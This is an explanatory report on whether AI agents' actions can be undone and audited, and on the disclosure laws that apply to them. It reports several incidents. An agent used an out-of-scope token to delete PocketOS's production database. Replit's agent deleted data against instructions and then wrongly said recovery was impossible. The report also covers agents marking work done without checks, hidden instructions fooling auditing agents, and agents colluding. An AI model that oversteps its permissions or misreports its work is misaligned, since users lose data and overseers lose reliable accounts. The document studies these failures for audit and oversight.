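The latest snapshot can't be used to undo the mistake because it contains it. Restoring the 9:00 snapshot loses 70 minutes of work, so the shop misses a one-hour target even though it took every snapshot on time. If the clerk had noticed the mistake at 9:41, the shop would have lost 41 minutes of work. If the restore takes until 11:00, a vendor might quote the recovery time as either 80 minutes, counted from the mistake at 9:40, or 50 minutes, counted from its discovery at 10:10.

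If the shop keeps its list of sent emails in the same database, the restore also erases the entries for these 30, and the agent may send them again. The agent might also pay refunds twice, because the payment provider would have a record of them but the shop's database would not. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites several recent works that found this danger in restoring agents from checkpoints. The remedy is to record which actions have already reached the outside world and to keep that record where the restore won't rewind it.

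### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, the company in Brinsa's example of "rogue" language, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day, before he knew whether Railway could recover anything.

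The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, a copy for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a Railway access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API did not require confirmation.

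According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were lost with it. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. His newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

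Abdelwahab confirms that the token had account-wide access and that the API deleted volumes immediately, without the dashboard's 48-hour delay. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed, though the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also reports that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer and that it recovered all of PocketOS's data, but he does not specify which copy it used. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported that by 30 April Crane was also saying that the data was back.

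Whether the deletion could be undone depended on who was trying to undo it. PocketOS alone could recover everything except the last three months of data. With Railway's help it apparently lost no data, but it waited more than 30 hours. PocketOS could not have counted on that help. When another customer lost a volume through the same API on 13 April and asked for any copy Railway might have, a Railway employee answered in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

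The agent wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It was also wrong about whether the deletion could be undone. When Crane later asked it to explain itself, it described deleting a volume as "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but Railway reversed the deletion within days.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups. The delay protects against the deletion of a volume, but not against commands that delete data inside it. A later customer, docrocket-mad, lost data to a command run within the database and, in the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same help as PocketOS. A reply called it a completely different scenario, without the same safeguards.

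### Replit, July 2025

In the Replit case, by contrast, the user could recover the data himself, but the agent told him he could not. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using Replit's agent to build an app. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a production database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent had direct access to it because development and live use shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. He had told the agent eleven times, in capitals, not to change anything. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable".

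The agent then told Lemkin that rollback did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every version. But on 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide had described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr attributes the agent's error to its lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. The agent's commands evidently had not reached the saved versions. SaaStr calls the recovery successful but does not say how many records were recovered or how much work was lost.

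In *AgentSWE*, agents' admissions of failure were much more reliable than their claims of success. But Lemkin's agent was wrong when it said his data could not be recovered, and if he had believed it, he might have given up data that was still there. The provider's documentation or a support engineer is a better source on whether data can be recovered than the agent that caused the damage.

### What products' checkpoints leave out

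Replit now separates development from production, but its rollback covers less than Lemkin needed. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, returning to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database. The customer must restore that separately, to any second in the past seven days or in another period they have chosen. This replaces the live data, and the customer cannot then return to a later point, so a mistyped time could permanently lose data. According to an older Replit page, a rollback did not restore the development database unless the user ticked a box.

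Undo features in coding agents can miss changes made by shell commands, the typed instructions that a computer's operating system carries out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's checkpoints track edits made with the agent's editing tools but not files that a shell command changes or deletes. Tabnine's command-line agent has the same exception. Microsoft's code editor lists agent edits that users can keep or undo one by one, but the list also omits changes made by terminal commands and scripts, according to Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*. An agent can delete a whole folder with one shell command, so these features can't undo some of the worst accidents.

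Checkpoints can also be missing where people supervise least. Tabnine makes none in the mode that skips approvals. Claude Code usually does not restore edits made by helper agents. In 2025, Cursor described its checkpoints as local and automatically cleaned up. A reply in its forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says that agents running in the background or in the cloud have no restore button, by design. Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to rely on version control for permanent history, which works for code but cannot undo a sent email or a payment.

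### Research on undo for agents

Research on whether agents' actions can be undone is recent and limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects were even rarer.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more complete systems. It takes snapshots of the agent's own files and running programs. For each change to an outside service, it records an action that would cancel the change, and a rollback runs these actions in reverse order. It blocks any call that it cannot cancel, so in the shop it would presumably block emails. In tests, it added 1% to 3% to the time that system and database tasks took, so the slowdown is a poor reason to leave such a feature out. But the only outside services the prototype handles are SQL databases,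 and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

Other designs show the approver what an undo would involve. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps in advance so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. The interface in *Task-State Governance* (2026) marks the effects that its undo button cannot reverse.

A vendor may instead claim that its agent will notice and repair its own mistakes. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, tested this with 129 errors that agents had made unprompted, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there, in 5,760 runs total. The best model fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and in 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it.

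Those rates include errors that may have been impossible to fix. By trying repairs on restored copies and reading the code, Dokme and colleagues showed that 57 of the errors were fixable and 15 were not, but they could not settle the other 57. Full recovery also required finishing the task and telling the user, if there was one, about the error. Even so, 12 of the 57 fixable errors were never corrected by any model, with or without help. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. A vendor's task success rate is therefore a poor measure of whether its agent corrects its own errors.

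*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower problem, in which an agent's payment goes through but the confirmation is lost. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. Of the tasks they could complete, they finished only 46.7% correctly after a lost confirmation. Software that simply tried the request again duplicated an outside action in 53.3% of trials. There were no duplicates when the receiving service recognised repeated requests by a key attached to each one. Larger commercial models showed a similar gap between doing the task and recovering, so a better model alone may not remove the need for such keys.

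### A restore drill

An auditor who wants to check the shop's rollback claim can run a drill:

1. Copy the shop's system, connect it to test accounts at the email and payment providers, and record the state of all three.
2. Do some damage with the agent's own credentials, by every route they allow. The PocketOS case shows why, since Railway's dashboard and API treated the same deletion differently.
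3. Try to delete the backups with those credentials.
4. Have a colleague make ordinary changes afterwards, some of them to the records the agent damaged.
5. Ask the employees who would be on duty to restore the system from the written instructions, without help from the vendor or the agent, and time them.
6. Check that the damage is gone, that the colleague's changes survive and that the shop's records agree with the providers'. Then restart the agent and see whether it repeats any email or payment.

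A restore can look perfect while destroying a colleague's later changes. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, made a later edit themselves, and then restored a snapshot. The later edit disappeared in all eight cases. A method that compared the original, the agent's version and the current version kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when the two edits overlapped. In a database test, undoing the agent's creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added. An auditor who checked only whether the database matched its starting state would have passed it, because the match was exact.

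A successful drill supports a limited claim. If the restore works 20 times out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A copy with a tenth of the data may also restore much faster than the real system. Because the auditor knows when the damage happened, the drill does not measure how long the shop would take to notice it. In the example of the 200 orders, that delay accounted for 30 of the 70 minutes of lost work.

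## Logs and auditors that outsiders can rely on

A restore drill can show that the online shop is able to reverse a refund, but not whether a clerk approved the refund. To check the approval, an outsider usually depends on a log written by the company or the agent itself.

### What a log entry must hold

To answer "did a person decide this?", an entry needs the action, the agent and model version, the permission the agent used, the approver, what the approver saw, and the time. Suppose the shop's log contains this invented entry:

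```
time:         2026-11-12 14:03:07
agent:        refund-agent
action:       pay_refund, order 48213
status:       approved
approved_by:  clerk-07
```

It seems to prove that a clerk approved the refund, but every event in the right-hand column would leave the same entry.

| The log must hold | The entry has | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The action, in detail | An order number but no amount | The clerk approved €20 and the agent paid €200 |
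| Agent and model version | A name only | The vendor had replaced the model that the shop tested |
| The permission used | Nothing | The agent paid with a key that works without approval |
| The approver | An account name | A script logged in as clerk-07 and approved everything |
| What the approver saw | Nothing | The screen showed only the order number |
| The times of approval and action | One time | The agent paid first and the clerk approved later |

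*Guarded Commits* (2026) similarly points out that a log that reads "Alice approved" doesn't identify the item or the version of the rules her approval covered. In its design, software compares the stored approval with the pending action and blocks the action if they don't match, which would stop the €200 payment.

What the approver saw is the hardest item to record. *ANASSA* (2026) includes "evidence viewed" in its approval record, but software can log only what it displayed, which the approver may not have read. The display may also lack information the approver needs, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action can lie outside it. For example, a €40 refund looks ordinary unless the approver knows that the customer has already had three refunds for the same parcel.

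### Who wrote the record

Even a full log entry is weak evidence if the agent wrote it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Its agent emails a document to a press address, and the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window under an employee's account. But the firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment on a separate server before the agent sends anything. The mail system recorded the delivery, but the server has no such approval, so the email broke the policy even though somebody may have clicked "confirm".

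Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim like the firm's until it specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. By this standard, the shop's "with human oversight" is too vague to check. The shop could instead claim that in November a clerk used the payment system to approve every refund above €50 before the agent paid it.

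A single refund above €50 without an approval contradicts that claim, provided the payment system's list of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence about every such refund. If the shop has lost an hour of approvals, Zhao would call the claim undecidable, unless another refund already contradicts it. The auditor would report the lost hour as a separate failure. An undecidable verdict is fair to a company with a broken disk, but it gives a dishonest company a reason to lose records, so a buyer should not treat it as a pass.

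### Hash chains and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters entry 2 from €400 to €40, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 3. Updating that copy changes entry 3's fingerprint, so it no longer matches the copy in entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

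Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry, recompute all the later ones and leave no mismatch. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, deals with this by letting operators store the latest fingerprint somewhere they cannot change it. If the shop sent its latest fingerprint to an auditor every night, it could secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last fingerprint was sent.

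A signature adds evidence of who vouches for the entries. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly this text. But if the shop holds the private key, it can also sign a false log.

Neither method shows that the log was complete or true when written. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), storing a record's hash shows that the record existed in that form by a certain time, not that its contents are true or that anyone authorised the action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness among the things it does not aim to provide. Zhao cites an experiment from the preprint *Hearsay* in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside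 that software flagged all 28.

Outsiders therefore need a second record that the agent doesn't write. *HANSARD* (2026) places independent recorders at points such as tool calls and numbers their entries. A missing entry leaves a visible gap in the numbering, but only on the channels it monitors. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request issues a receipt. The shop can use its payment provider's statement in a similar way. If the statement lists 60 refunds and the agent's log lists 57, three are missing from the log. But the statement can't show whether a clerk approved any of the 60.

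### Signed web requests

ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites, and its successor does too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how website owners can check that a request came from ChatGPT. Their site fetches OpenAI's public key from chatgpt.com and tests the signature against it.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a given address signed certain parts of the request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, states that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol does not authenticate human users, and the "user" who directs an agent may be another system. A shop that receives a signed order therefore can't tell from the signature whether a customer confirmed it or a scheduled task placed it.

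Willison captured one of ChatGPT Agent's signatures in August 2025. It covered the site, the type of request, the page and the agent's address, and was valid for an hour. It had no field for a person's approval and did not cover the body of the request, where an order form usually puts items and quantities. The draft lets agents sign extra fields, so OpenAI could add one stating that the user had confirmed a purchase. Signing it would make it hard for OpenAI to deny having made the statement, but the shop would still have to trust OpenAI that it was true.

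### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a protected part of a processor measures the code and settings loaded into it and signs the result. An auditor compares that measurement with the one published for the approved version. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives records made this way its highest evidence grade, because even the company running the agent would have trouble fabricating them.

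A developer can remove an approval gate after an auditor has inspected the code, and attestation would help detect this. If the measurement covers the gate and its settings, the auditor can confirm that the version with the gate ran. But attestation doesn't prove that the code behaved correctly, and an attacker who compromises the hardware can defeat it. Ghanem and Al-Bander also mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, which attesting the package alone would not have revealed. Nor could attestation show that the clerk, rather than a script, clicked at the gate, or that the clerk had looked at the refund.

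### "Auditable Agents" and its scan of six projects

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five dimensions that a system needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

- Action recoverability means that the auditor can reconstruct what the agent did. A log that records "refund tool called" without the amount fails.
- Lifecycle coverage means that the log includes retries, refusals and approvals. If a clerk refused a €200 refund and the agent then split it into two of €100, the auditor needs to see the refusal.
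- Policy checkability means that the log has the fields needed to decide whether an action followed a rule. One missing field can make a rule uncheckable, however many events the log holds.
- Responsibility attribution means that the auditor can trace an action back through any other agents to whoever started it.
- Evidence integrity runs from unprotected records through append-only and hash-chained ones to signed ones. Signing a log late cannot rule out changes made before the signature.

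To show that ordinary projects fall short, the team ran Agent Audit, the scanner that Zhang, Nian and Zhao built, on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

These findings are only indirect evidence about auditing, because a tool that dangerously runs whatever command the model sends may still log every command perfectly. Nian and colleagues call the scan a proxy and acknowledge that they built the scanner themselves. Some findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the highest confidence tier. When the team scanned OpenClaw with a later version, automatic triage set aside 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges.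 The five dimensions are a useful checklist even if the scan is weak evidence, though the team has not yet used them to audit a deployed system from start to finish.

### Unverified work in one developer's logs

Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, used logs to check an agent's claims that it had finished. They took 45 sessions in which one of them worked with the Copilot agent in Microsoft's code editor between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and looked for a check, such as a test or trial run, after the last code edit.

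The classifier found no such check in 224 of the 893 episodes that changed code (25.1%). Khan then inspected samples by hand and found that 25 of 30 episodes labelled unverified were labelled correctly, as were 29 of 30 labelled verified. In 1,000 episodes, the classifier would label 251 unverified. At the error rates in Khan's samples, about 209 of those would be unverified, as would about 25 of the other 749, which gives a corrected rate of 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The rate was higher in the agent's to-do lists, where 186 of the 322 items it marked complete after editing files (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark.

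An episode counts as "verified" if a check ran, whether or not it passed. The agent itself ran the checks in the logs, so the three quarters of episodes labelled "verified" don't show that a person looked at the work. The logs also leave out any testing the developer did outside the editor, so the developer may have checked some of the "unverified" work. The rate also depends on what counts as a check. An early version of the classifier put it at 42.1%, partly because it didn't recognise some of the agent's less formal tests. The figure covers one developer and one product, so it can't be generalised to other teams, but readers can see exactly how Khan and Kumar K S reached it.

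The same logs show how a record can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 failed or had no recorded result. A log that recorded each edit when the agent requested it would show those 40 as done.

### Grading an auditor's independence

An auditor can be independent of a company's management and still depend on its software and records. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes.

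| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators | Another team in the same reporting line | A separate firm that the company pays | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| Substrate: what AI components the two share | The same model, tools and hosting | A different model version, with shared tools or hosting | A different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned components, and fixed checks that anyone can repeat |
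| Evidence: who could alter it unnoticed | The agent, which wrote it | The operator or provider, who controls the logs | Nobody after signing, because an outsider holds a fingerprint | Nobody, unless they compromise the hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three axis scores, because someone can get an undeserved clean report by exploiting a weakness on just one axis. A regulator's auditor who uses the audited company's model and accepts the agent's own account scores 3, 0 and 0, so the grade is 0, whereas an average would give 1.

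The substrate axis matters when the auditor uses AI, because an instruction hidden in an invoice that fools one agent will probably fool another built on the same model. Adding more such auditors therefore helps little. If their errors have correlation ρ, *n* auditors are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement by Kohli in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

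They then calculate how often an audit would find and report four faults that a purchasing agent had missed:

| Fault | Axis that decides | Company's own audit (1, 0, 1) | Regulator's auditor using company logs (3, 3, 1) | Hired firm with attested records (2, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction suppresses a warning | Substrate | 5.9% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Duplicate invoice with a changed payee | Substrate | 5.9% | 100% | 90.0% |
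| Operator rewrites the log afterwards | Evidence | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The audited and auditing agents secretly coordinate | Substrate, if records are tamper-evident | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

No experiment produced these percentages. To get 5.9%, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when two agents come from the same model family, 90% of the second agent's misses have causes in common with the first's. Of 100 faults the first agent missed, the second would then catch about ten. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, which leaves about six. Plausible changes to those two assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% figure falls to 45.8% under a less generous reading of the highest substrate grade.

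The zeros follow from the rule that an auditor cannot find a fault if someone could have removed every trace of it, so they don't depend on either number. For a rewritten log, the rule is nearly a logical certainty, though an employee could still reveal the change or a bank statement could contradict the log. The company's own audit also did worse than the hired firm with attested records under every alternative tested.

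Using the lowest score as the overall grade is cautious, but it can mislead. An internal team with a different model and attested records scores 1, 3 and 3, so its grade is 1. Yet in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, its worst result across the four faults is 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for an audit that scores 2 on every axis, which has a grade of 2. They therefore want auditors to publish all three scores. Their model also leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors discover, so a team that opened the invoices would do better than the table shows.

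### Self-audits and outside auditors who use company logs

Suppose the vendor of the shop's refund agent has its own risk team audit the agent, using the vendor's logs and a second agent that runs on the same AI model. This audit scores 1, 0 and 1, so its grade is 0, the same as if the agent had reported on itself. Hiring an outside firm that uses the same AI model would not raise the grade, even with tamper-evident records. Under the grading model's assumptions, the vendor would gain more by keeping its own team, switching the auditing agent to another vendor's AI model and producing the records in attested hardware.

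Suppose the vendor hires an outside auditor, as six US companies have agreed to do under the White House Accord. If the auditor uses unrelated software but relies on the vendor's ordinary logs, it scores 2, 3 and 1. By the same formula, it would report 77.3% of the hidden instructions and 90% of the duplicate invoices, but none of the rewritten logs or secret coordination. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would miss both.

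None of the four faults involves hidden workers or a clerk who approves without reading. If contractors typed the agent's replies, their work might not appear in its log, and attesting the log would not reveal that work. An auditor looking for them needs payroll records and internal figures such as those on nate's restricted dashboard. Ghanem and Al-Bander partly address this by asking that each important record state what it covers, what it excludes and whether the observation finished. They cite a register of web pages in which 74 readings stopped at the software's limit of about 8 MB. Their fingerprints were correct, but only for the part of each page the software had read.

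### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A log detailed enough to show what a clerk saw also contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and may contain passwords. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 raw records, from 16 of the 45 sessions. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that stronger evidence makes this problem worse, because it means keeping more records for longer. They suggest protecting only the records that the audit's conclusions depend on.

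Designers can limit what a log reveals in several other ways. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its entries and lets the company disclose them one at a time. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends different views for different readers, so that a customer sees only the action that affected them, while an auditor sees what each credential permits, the versions in use and any overrides. *aiAuthZ* makes old contents unreadable but keeps their fingerprints, so an auditor can still verify the chain and confirm that the system recorded an approval, but can no longer see what the clerk approved. A company should therefore keep the contents readable until the period for disputes and audits has passed.

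Companies may also object that prompts and settings reveal how their products work. They could give an auditor confidential access to the logs on their own systems and let the auditor publish only the method, the counts and the verdict. The public would then have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence would matter more. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, an audit cannot score above 1 for substrate if either side withholds which models and tools it uses.

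The extra computing is a weak objection to these logs. Nian and colleagues report that their system, which checks each tool call and writes a signed record, typically adds 8.3 milliseconds, while a model takes seconds to respond. In the Soei study, the protected log was a fifth of the size of the raw one, and software verified all of it in about a third of a second. These figures come from the tools' own developers and leave out the time people spend on the audit, which is a larger burden than the computing.

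Sampling reduces that expense. An auditor could pick 300 of the shop's 20,000 monthly refunds at random and check each one for a valid approval. If all 300 had one, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the month's refunds lacked one. But if only one of the 20,000 refunds were unapproved, the sample would have a 1.5% chance of including it, so sampling can test whether refunds are routinely approved but can't rule out rare exceptions. The auditor should also draw the sample from the payment provider's statement, because a sample from the shop's own log can't include refunds that the log omits.

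## Disclosure and reporting duties in law

An auditor can sample the shop's refunds only if the shop hands over its records. As of December 2026, no general law in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom makes companies publish an ordinary agent's permissions, how often people approve its actions or whether its rollback works. The EU has the most detailed duties, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, and most don't apply until December 2027 or later. US law mainly punishes false claims, and UK regulators are applying existing law to agents.

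### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", according to the summary *EU AI Act FAQ*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

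An agent is therefore high-risk on the same terms as any other AI system. It must either be part of a regulated product whose safety depends on it, such as a medical device, or have a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These cover an office agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that files documents or an online shop's agent that handles refunds.

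Under the Act, the classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, including any purpose stated in its sales material or instructions. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, usually the developer. A provider that advertises a general office agent for screening applicants can make it high-risk. If a deployer chooses that use itself, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the original provider's terms could leave the deployer without the information it needs to meet its new duties.

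Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Providers of other systems may argue that their agent only does the preparation and a person makes the decision. Overstating human review could therefore help a provider avoid the rules that require it.

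Providers that rely on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, as activeMind.legal's *Article 49* sets out. But the July amendments removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the entry, so the public will see only which condition the provider relied on. National authorities can ask for the full assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would count several agents as one system if they work together towards a high-risk decision, so a company could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among them.

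### What high-risk agents' providers and deployers owe

| Article | Who owes what to whom | Permissions | Oversight | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The provider builds in automatic logs | Not required by name | Names of human checkers, for remote biometric identification only | Not required |
| 13, information | The provider gives the deployer instructions for use | Only through capabilities and intended purpose | A description of the oversight measures | Not required by name |
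| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it | Not required by name | People must be able to override and stop it | People must be able to "reverse the output" |
| 26, deployers | The deployer assigns overseers, keeps logs for at least six months and informs affected workers | Not required by name | Overseers need competence, training and authority | Not required |
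| 49, registration | The provider, and any public body that deploys the system, enter it in an EU database | Not required by name | Through the instructions for use, with exceptions | Not required |
| 73, serious incidents | The provider reports to the national authority | Only if relevant to the investigation | Only if relevant to the investigation | Corrective action, which may include a restore |

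Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list the fields the logs must include. A log could meet this requirement without showing what an approver saw. The deployer keeps the log and doesn't have to publish it.

The oversight duties are more specific. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must give them the authority to act. But the Act sets no maximum number of cases per reviewer and requires no test with planted errors. For example, the deployer of an agent that ranks job applicants could appoint a trained recruiter with full authority and then send her 400 applications an hour. A regulator might well find this oversight ineffective, but would have to prove it without a numerical standard.

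The phrase "reverse the output" is the closest the Act comes to rollback. A recruiter can reverse the rejection of an application by reopening it, but can't reverse the email that announced the rejection. The Act also doesn't require a drill to test whether an earlier state can be restored.

The public part of the database describes products, and most private deployers don't register. An entry could include the provider's instructions on approval gates without showing which customers have turned the gates off. Public bodies, however, must register their use. According to Springlex, a site that reproduces the Act, their entries include a summary of an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. That assessment covers human oversight, so the summary may describe how the body supervises its system.

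A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must normally report it within 15 days of learning of it, according to the copy of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

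After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This would preserve the kind of evidence investigators would need in a case like Summer Yue's. But the report goes to an authority, and Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### Later dates and stronger powers

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, the European Union postponed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

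The amendments did not postpone Articles 49 and 73, which are in other parts of the Act and have formally applied since August 2026. But the amendments did postpone the article that defines a high-risk system, so a provider probably does not have to register systems or report incidents until that article applies.

If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the system is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers change agents often, so this exemption may not last long for most products. Providers and regulators could disagree about whether replacing the model or removing an approval gate counts as a "significant" change.

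The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose model and product come from the same company. This would cover an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model, but not HubSpot's Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's. The Office can demand access to a system, order a company to keep documents, inspect its premises, question its staff and appoint independent auditors. A company can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply.

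These powers resemble those used to expose Presto's off-site workers, and the Office must publish its decisions on binding commitments and breaches. But the Office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which imposes few duties on agents that are not high-risk.

### EU duties that cover ordinary agents

One of those duties is in Article 50, which has applied since August 2026. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* links the duty to the risk of impersonation or deceit. Article 50 requires the shop's customers to be told when software is answering them, but not when a contractor is typing the answers behind a supposed AI agent.

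The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to addressing whether a person made a decision. If an organisation makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, it must disclose this and give meaningful information about the logic. The person can usually ask for a human to intervene. Refusing a loan is significant enough, but refusing a €20 refund probably isn't. Because the rule covers only decisions that are solely automated, companies have a reason to say that a person reviews theirs, but a clerk who approves everything without reading it doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

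### False claims in the United States

US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about material facts, and the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Both apply to claims about agents, as the cases over Presto, nate and Air AI showed. Vendors also must not mislead investors or customers about an agent's permissions, oversight or rollback, so the claim that "every refund needs a person's approval" is as open to challenge as the claim that an agent is "fully autonomous".

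Neither law contains a general duty to report these facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main securities anti-fraud rule, silence alone is not a misleading statement. A company is liable for an omission if it makes what the company did say misleading. Listed companies must describe material risks in their filings, but no standard form requires them to report an automation rate or the result of a restore test.

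A vendor that publishes a precise intervention rate takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. The law can therefore make published claims more accurate while giving companies a reason to publish fewer of them. Buyers can counter this by asking for the rate in writing before they sign a contract.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports from developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

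- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statute reserves "catastrophic" for certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
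- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An ordinary agent failure meets none of these. The deletion of PocketOS's database, for example, injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Yue's agent disobeyed its user, which is different from deceiving its developer. Even an agent mistake that bankrupted a small company would usually fall outside the statute.

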